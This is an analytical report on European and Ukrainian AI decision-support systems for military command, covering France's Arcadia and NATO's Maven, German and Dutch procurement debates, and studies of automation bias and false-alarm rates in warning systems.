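Britain appears to be keeping other options open. *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a Defense News article reposted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, quotes two French officers on British plans. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said in June 2026 that Britain was working on an AI-enabled command system similar to the French one and discussing how to connect it to Maven. Colonel Frédéric Vola added that the British had a well-established concept but not yet "all the technological building blocks". Both officers were promoting a French system, so they are not the best judges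 of Britain's progress. That month, Dutch officials were also talking to Britain and others about jointly developing a European system.

This account of Britain does not cover how the British Army's Asgard project works or how well it has performed. DSEI Gateway News treats Asgard as another name for the digital targeting web.

### Arcadia and Berthier

France is developing Arcadia, which Justel calls "our response to Maven". Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus are among the companies working on it with the army (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). They are building on Artemis, a French defence ministry project that began in 2022 and uses AI to process large amounts of military data.

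NATO's Maven also draws on Mistral and Safran AI, so the two systems may share some of their AI. They differ more in the software that joins the data together and in who controls it.

The French Army has also developed its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. According to Justel, it summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps draft courses of action, while commanders make the decisions. The army does not appear to have published an error rate for any of these tasks, including drafting courses of action, which is the hardest to check.

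Arcadia also stores its data differently from Delta. Delta's servers are abroad, so a Ukrainian unit that loses its internet connection loses the live map. Justel said France would connect its command posts to servers in the field through a mesh network, where data can take several routes. The French army already has a network of data hubs and is buying more.

A simple example shows the advantage. Suppose every link works 80% of the time and two command posts want to share a sighting. If both have to go through a central server, both of their links must be working, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In a mesh with a third post nearby, they can use a direct link, which fails 20% of the time, or go through the third post, which fails 36% of the time. The chance that at least one route works is

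1 − (0.20 × 0.36) ≈ 93%.

The real gain is probably smaller, because a jammer can cut several links at once. But a command post that loses every link can keep working with the data on its own server. Defence24, a Polish defence news site, relates this to Ukraine, where connections are fragile and command posts are targets.

Field servers have disadvantages too. An enemy could capture a server in a French command vehicle, whereas Delta's servers are abroad, out of reach of Russian troops. Posts that lose contact with each other also have to combine their maps and remove duplicate entries when the connection returns.

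### Trials up to corps level

The French Army tried Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. Orion 26 is more informative about the level of command. It ran from October 2025 to the end of April 2026, and its main land element tested new command technology and methods at the headquarters of the 1st French Army Corps and the 1st French Division, according to Ebbutt's *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise ‘Orion 26'*.

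Defense News' *France puts mobile corps command to the test in major war scenario* (2026) describes one of the corps's command posts, which troops had set up within a few hours around six armoured vehicles full of computing and communications equipment. It was due to move again shortly to follow five divisions advancing east. The corps commanded French, Polish, British, Italian and Spanish divisional headquarters, and the plan placed a mobile forward post some 80 to 100 kilometres from the fighting. Staff who move this often can't depend on a fixed cable to a distant data centre, so they have a practical reason to carry their servers with them.

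Arcadia has been used in the Orion exercise at roughly the level of a Ukrainian corps, well below SHAPE. It is not publicly known whether the corps commander consulted it before moving a division. Orion also relied partly on simulation, which limits its value as a test, as it does for NATO's Steadfast Deterrence.

The third trial took place at CWIX, NATO's interoperability event in Poland, which ran from 8 to 26 June 2026. France does not appear to have published Arcadia results from any of the three trials.

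France plans to offer Arcadia to its European partners and has demonstrated it to NATO. Justel said several countries were interested, and summarised their usual reaction as "we've kind of gone with Maven because there's no choice". He did not name the countries, and he has a system to promote. But the Dutch defence ministry independently told its parliament that Palantir dominates the market, which makes that reaction believable.

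### The argument over Federated Mission Networking

France also has a technical objection to Maven. Justel told reporters that the army had designed Arcadia to comply with Federated Mission Networking (FMN), NATO's standards for connecting different nations' command systems, but that Maven had not incorporated them.

Palantir replied to Ruitenberg that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. It said Maven had proven its compliance with two NATO data-security standards, which it called "key building blocks" of FMN. SHAPE's spokesman, Martin O'Donnell, said Maven was compatible and allowed interoperability, but that nations were free to choose their own systems. Colonel Arnel David, who directs SHAPE's Maven task force, said Maven already worked with more than 10 NATO systems and that his team was trying to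 secure the final certification.

No one claimed in these replies that Maven had full certification in June 2026, so Justel was right that something was missing. But if Maven meets the two security standards, he exaggerated when he said that it had not integrated the requirements. His claim about Arcadia concerned its design, and he didn't say that NATO had certified it either.

Systems that don't share a standard can still exchange data if engineers build a separate connection for each pair. For 32 nations, each with a different system, that would take 496 connections (32 × 31 ÷ 2). With FMN, each nation would have to fit its system to only one standard, but a central Maven would also need only one connection per nation, so the number of connections alone does not favour France's approach.

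The stronger French argument is that a published standard gives each nation more control over its own system. A nation can replace that system without asking a company or its allies, whereas if every nation connects through Maven, a change to Palantir's software could force all of them to adapt. However, a standard can take longer to put into use. Ukraine's team spent years testing Delta at CWIX, and an army that needs to share targets next month may prefer a connection that already works.

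The two systems could also coexist. Palantir told Ruitenberg that it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia, or any other national system". Integration would let French officers send their operational picture to SHAPE without running Maven themselves, though it wouldn't reduce NATO's dependence on Palantir.

### Germany says not for now

Germany's objection is mainly about who can access the data. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that he did not see contracts with Palantir "happening at all at the moment". According to Reuters' *Germany’s military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026), he was interested in what the software could do but found it "simply inconceivable" to let industry staff into the national database. He did not criticise the software's accuracy, and his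 wording left room for a different decision later.

*Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026) reports wider German concerns about transparency, control of data and reliance on an American supplier. The cybersecurity expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker told Koschyk and Joslyn that Palantir's product is a "black box", meaning its users can't see how it works.

Germany still wants software of this kind. According to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech*, Handelsblatt reported a shortlist of Almato from Stuttgart, the Berlin start-up Orcrist and ChapsVision from Paris. The military planned to test their products that summer and award a contract by the end of the year. The software would run in a private cloud that the armed forces want to build for themselves.

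By September, Germany appeared to be considering more tools and to be further from finishing. Most of the 30 tools under review came from German companies, according to a Reuters report carried in Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*. The 30 may include tools for other jobs, since the three shortlisted companies were competing for one part of the cloud project. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full introduction in 2028. The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* put the prototype about 18 months away, but the second quarter of 2027 began only seven months after Daum spoke.

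Germany's letter of intent with Ukraine on Delta does not necessarily compete with this project. The head of the German Army expected Delta to help most with uncrewed systems, while the cloud is meant to combine data from across the armed forces. If both go ahead, Germany will have to connect them to each other and to NATO's Maven.

### The Dutch plan to stop using Palantir

Unlike Germany, the Netherlands already uses Palantir's software in its armed forces. On 29 September 2025, *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, Kathmann and colleagues, 2025) asked the government to become independent of the company. The motion objected that Dutch regulators had no access to the software's source code. It asked the government to demand that the code be public, argue for open standards in NATO, and buy or develop full alternatives, possibly with countries such as Germany.

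The lower house adopted the motion three days later. Opposition to Palantir came from both left and right. The vote record in Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* lists 11 parties in favour of the motion, from the Socialist Party to the far-right Forum for Democracy.

Parliament returned to the matter on 20 May 2026, when Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen*, asked the government to move to European alternatives on the grounds that the German armed forces had decided against Palantir. Dassen described the German position more firmly than Daum had three weeks earlier. On 2 June, a member of parliament asked about a press report that Palantir could access secret defence data.

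State Secretary for Defence Derk Boswijk responded with a policy of two tracks. Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026) describes the main track as a European decision support system, whose basic version the ministry expects to have in operation by mid-2028. Until then, on the second track, the forces will continue to use Palantir under three conditions:

- Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and security clearance may enter the network.
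- All data stays under Dutch control in a private cloud within the Netherlands.
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, such as catalogues, records of where data came from, and usage statistics.

These rules address much of Daum's worry about industry staff, but not all of it, because metadata can be revealing. If officers suddenly open a data set on bridges in one region ten times as often as usual, someone who sees only the catalogue and the usage statistics could guess where they are planning an operation.

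Boswijk (2026) wrote in *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026* that Palantir's software fitted the needs of military operators seamlessly and helped the Dutch forces work with NATO. He gave no measurements, but as a minister who wants to replace the software, he has little reason to exaggerate its quality.

The date of the changeover is uncertain. In a debate on 2 July, Dassen proposed a motion to end all use of Palantir within two years and mentioned NATO's Maven by name. According to *Materieel*, the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, Boswijk advised against the motion. He said he wanted to wind down the use of Palantir within two years but would not promise to end it completely by then, because several NATO countries were now using it. In a letter three days earlier, he had said he expected only the basic version of the European system by mid-2028,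 with a gradual phase-out afterwards. Two years from the debate is July 2028, so even a short delay to the European system would mean using Palantir beyond that date.

A delay seems likely. In June 2026 the ministry was still working out the technical building blocks and studying what European companies could offer. An internal note, Ministerie van Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’*, says the government's 2026 defence plan includes the investment, but six days later Boswijk wrote that the ministry was still working out how much money it needed.

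Adopting another country's system could save time. Boswijk had spoken to his French and German counterparts, and his officials were also talking to Britain and Norway about a joint development plan. In September, Van der Burg confirmed in *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir* (2026) that the ministry was still in contact with France and other countries about such a plan, but he did not announce an agreement or say that the Netherlands would adopt Arcadia.

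### A correct picture and a dependable supplier

European governments are mostly asking whether a foreign company or government could read their data, change the software or withdraw it. Ukraine's worst publicly known failures came from false reports by its own units. Ukraine controls Delta's development, but brigades still deceived their corps about Siversk. Running Arcadia entirely on French servers would not prevent it from wrongly showing a trench as occupied if the brigade responsible had lied.

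A supplier can provide an accurate picture and still limit its use. The Ukrainian general whom the Americans corrected with their data early in the war had good reason to trust what they showed him. But Washington withheld precise targeting data, so he couldn't count on seeing everything.

Justel raised a similar concern about Maven. According to UNDEF's repost, he said that NATO's version had different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance". He offered no measurements. If he is right, allies could depend on an American product that gives them a less accurate picture than American officers get.

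The Dutch safeguards protect better against spying than against a withdrawal of support. Data in a Dutch cloud stays there if relations with Washington deteriorate, but the forces would still need Palantir to repair faults and update the software. Publishing the source code, as the Dutch parliament asked, would help outside experts look for hidden functions. The code alone would not show how well a neural network finds tanks, because that depends on what the network learned in training.

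A supplier could also change what the map shows without meaning to. If an update raises the score that detection software requires to count an object, some poorly visible vehicles disappear from the map, and an officer may conclude that the road is empty. An army can guard against this by testing every new version on its own set of labelled images. If the old version found 800 of 1,000 vehicles and the new one finds 700, staff know about the change before they rely on the map. They don't need the source code for this test. Dutch or German forces that used Arcadia would have the same reason to run it, since they would depend on French suppliers.

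## Do these systems inform commanders' decisions or begin to make them?

An officer who finds a howitzer on Delta's map still has to decide whether to attack it, when, and with what. Developers in Ukraine and NATO are now building software that proposes answers to those questions. The commander keeps the formal right to refuse a proposal, but the software influences which options he considers and how long he spends on them.

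### From a marker to a ranked list

The clearest public description of how such software works is of Model No. 32, an artillery planning tool that NATO's Allied Command Transformation developed with the Ukrainian armed forces. According to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*, the tool generates possible plans from the mission, available guns, ammunition and firing positions. It discards plans that violate logistics, ballistics or engagement-zone limits, then ranks the rest.

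Both steps contain choices that a commander would otherwise make himself. If the ammunition count is out of date, the software may discard a workable plan, and the commander will never see it. Ranking also requires a rule for comparing unlike things. Suppose plan A takes 10 minutes and 60 shells, while plan B takes 25 minutes and 20 shells. A simple rule would be

cost = minutes + (w × shells)

where w is the number of minutes that one shell is worth. If w is 0.2, A costs 22 and B costs 29, so A comes first. If w is 0.5, A costs 40 and B costs 35, so B comes first. The order changes at 0.375. These numbers are invented, and the real rule isn't public, but any ranking needs a choice of this kind. An engineer who makes it months in advance can't know how short of shells a particular brigade will be.

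Software can rank both plans and information. An expert interviewed in ArmyInform's *Artificial intelligence in headquarters* (2025) described tools that order intelligence by relevance, timeliness and "weighting factors". A commander may be entitled to read the report ranked last, but probably won't get to it on a busy night.

### What commanders can use now

Ukraine's defence ministry wants SPECTR, the assistant that connects to Delta, to find patterns in battlefield data, recommend plans, predict the enemy's next steps and take over routine staff work. SPECTR comes from the Defence AI Centre A1, which the ministry founded in March 2026 with British support. By September several combat units were testing it, according to UNN. 24 Kanal points out that its predictions still need testing in real scenarios.

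SPECTR is different from the assistant that every Delta user already has. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* describes a help tool that explains, for example, how to draw a route on the map. The tool handles about a quarter of the questions users submit through Delta's web support window, and the ministry doesn't describe it as giving advice about the battle.

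An armed forces research institute is developing another adviser, Marichka, for the commanders of brigades, corps and larger groupings. It calculates the balance of forces and models possible courses of action. According to Censor.NET, the institute's head, Colonel Yurii Kliat, said in July that planning an action now takes 6 to 12 hours and about 20 documents, and forecast that Marichka would cut the time to minutes. TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* reports that the developers had tried it only on test data.

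Model No. 13, another joint product with NATO, predicts Russian drone activity for the next day. Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO*, a Romanian summary of Business Insider's reporting, explains that the model divides the area 5 to 50 kilometres beyond the line of contact into cells. For each cell, it gives the expected intensity of attacks and reconnaissance, with a range of possible values. The range lets a commander see how uncertain the forecast is, but the commander still has to decide what to do about it.

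At SHAPE, Maven suggests courses of action by assessing which NATO forces are nearest, how long they would need to strike and how much fuel they would use, according to 24 Kanal's summary of reporting by The Times. The summary doesn't cover who has to approve a suggestion.

| System | What it offers | Latest public status | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTR | Plans and predicted enemy moves | In test with several combat units, September 2026 | A human commander |
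| Marichka | Courses of action for brigades and above | Working mock-up, July 2026 | The commander |
| Model No. 32 | Ranked artillery plans | Prototype in test, October 2026 | No public rule |
| Model No. 13 | Forecast of drone attacks | First front-line use reported, autumn 2026 | Recommends no action |
| Maven at SHAPE | Options by forces, time and fuel | System in use; no public example of an adopted option | No public rule |
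| Tsvok's single operating system | Recommendations from front-line units to strategic command | Planned | A human, under present policy |

Tsvok described the last of these to the Reuters journalist Hunder in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm' of warfare*. He wants one system to analyse data from the whole 1,200-kilometre front and recommend decisions at every level. In April he told the Associated Press that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away.

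Tsvok's present policy is "human in the loop", meaning that AI recommends and a person makes the final decision. He allows for exceptions, and in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) he gives the example of an automatic gun turret facing a known direction of attack, which could fire by itself if its operators were absolutely certain that no friendly troops were in the area. Ukrainian commanders have sometimes been badly wrong about where their own troops were because units misreported their positions.

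He also told LB.ua that he judges AI by whether it shortens the kill chain, makes strikes more accurate and helps Ukraine reach its goal of eliminating 50,000 Russian personnel a month. His centre was still working out how to measure AI's contribution. The choice of measure will matter, because software tuned to maximise enemy losses could rank a strike that would cause heavy losses above a necessary task such as covering a withdrawal.

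### Does faster planning leave more time to think?

Supporters expect these systems to give leaders more time and an accurate picture that can correct false beliefs, as Maven did for a Ukrainian general early in the war. For example, if a brigade expects an attack in eight hours and planning takes six, the commander has two hours left to question the plan and brief his battalions. Software that drafts the plan in ten minutes would leave him almost the full eight.

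Part of that saving should be uncontroversial. If most of Kliat's 6 to 12 hours goes into writing the 20 documents, software could save much of that time without recommending anything.

But a commander gets more time to think only if he doesn't use the hours AI saves to attack earlier. If both armies plan in ten minutes and then attack immediately, neither commander gains time to think. Tsvok's own case for AI, as he told the Associated Press, is that "we need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making". He also told Hunder that humans could eventually slow the process down, and asked "how do we keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose?"

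Critics worry mainly that commanders who use these systems keep their legal authority but exercise less of it. A commander may sign every order but have only two minutes to choose among three plans that software selected, based on reports that software ranked.

Human staffs also narrow a commander's choices, but the commander can ask a staff officer why he dropped an option, and the officer may admit that he wasn't sure. Tsvok accepts that AI systems should be able to explain their outputs, but this may help less than it seems, because an explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that headquarters may also make hasty or under-resourced decisions because they overestimate what the software can do.

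### What cadets did with bad advice

Researchers can test whether officers accept software's advice too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

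In May 2025, researchers gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same test used in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds, and some features were hard to see. After most answers, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

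The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check it. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, a cadet had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and a member of the public 18.2%, according to the study's statistical model. Cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft during practice (77% correct against 52%), but the difference in following wrong advice remains after adjusting for practice scores.

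Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates distrust of AI, because the study counts every failure to switch to correct advice as a rejection, and many participants had presumably already given the right answer. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

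Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which is perhaps the most encouraging result. The description made little difference to the young members of the public. Officers can make the same distinction only if they have honest test results, and there appear to be no public error rates for the recommendations that SPECTR or NATO's Maven produces.

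The experiment is good evidence that future officers don't automatically obey a machine, but weaker evidence about a general using Maven. The cadets took part for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The researchers can't say whether training caused the difference, and they surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also measured only whether people followed wrong advice. The design could not detect people missing something because the software raised no alert, which may be just as common in an operations centre.

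Two features of the task probably made automation bias less likely. Participants could check the advice against a picture, which an officer can't do with a recommended plan. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who opens SPECTR and asks for options sees the software's answer first and may never form their own.

Better software won't necessarily stop officers from relying too heavily on its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, since an officer who has found nothing wrong in 200 recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely.

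### An alarm that is usually wrong

Even an officer with no automation bias can misjudge a warning if he doesn't know how rare the event is. Suppose software watches for signs that a neighbouring country is preparing to attack. It catches 95% of real preparations and raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that preparations are under way on any given day, an alert has about a 4.5% chance of being right.

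Over 10,000 days, there would be preparations on 10, and the software would catch 9.5 of them on average. It would also raise about 200 false alarms on the other 9,990 days. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 199.8) ≈ 4.5%.

An officer told that the system is "95% accurate" might believe after an alert that war is almost certain, when the chance is less than one in twenty. The alert still raises the probability about 45-fold, which justifies moving a satellite or telephoning an ally, but hardly mobilising an army.

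The same software's alerts would be right far more often over a battlefield. If it examined places where an enemy vehicle was present 30% of the time, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 95% of its alerts would be right. Most alerts from a good detector are real in an ongoing war because hostile activity is common. In peacetime, such activity is so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real warnings.

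Mistakes are also harder to correct in a crisis than at the front, where a drone's camera usually exposes a false target. In the example, officers would see about 20 false alarms and one real warning every 1,000 days, so they would have almost no real cases to learn from. They might be ignoring the system by the time the real warning arrived. If they responded to a false alarm by moving troops to the border, the other side's software could detect the movement and raise its own alarm.

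In this way, an error in a warning system could lead to escalation even if no machine has the authority to start a war. The argument rests on arithmetic and incentives. Kahn and colleagues discuss the risk of miscalculation and inadvertent escalation, but their aircraft test doesn't measure either. There is also no public record of a Maven alert causing NATO to move troops.

Even a correct alert may mislead commanders. Maven could accurately flag Russian airborne troops moving towards Estonia when the troops are only going to an exercise. More training on satellite images would not enable it to determine what the Russian leadership intends.

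### When every level sees the same picture

A second source could make the warning much more useful, but only if it is independent. If another system with the same error rates also raised an alarm, based on separate evidence, the probability that preparations were real would rise from 4.5% to about 69%.

Tsvok's plan for one system at every level could therefore seriously weaken the protection that several approvals provide. Suppose a battalion, a corps and the General Staff each have a 70% chance of noticing a bad recommendation. If they judge it independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they all consult the same database and its wrong entries lead them to miss the same bad recommendations, all three will miss 30% of them, and three approvals will protect no better than one.

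Delta already encourages this to some extent because it is the army's official channel for data exchange. Commanders can still seek other information, as Syrskyi did. But independent sources take time to maintain, and staff under pressure to decide in minutes will be tempted to do without them.

Political leaders are the last to see a proposal and have the least opportunity to check it. NATO's Council needs the agreement of 32 governments. If SHAPE can prepare a plan in minutes, those governments become the slowest part of the process, and someone is likely to suggest that they give military commanders more authority in advance. The governments would have to agree to that openly, but they might not notice a smaller change, in which SHAPE's staff bring them the plan that Maven ranked first and they have no time to ask about the alternatives.

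Armies can guard against some of this through procedure. Staff could record their own assessment before opening the software's recommendation, as the West Point cadets did, and show leaders at least one option that the software rejected. CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context their forces may use decision support. Under such a rule, a corps could let Model No. 32 propose artillery plans every day, while SHAPE could require a separate assessment from people using other sources before it acted on a warning of war.
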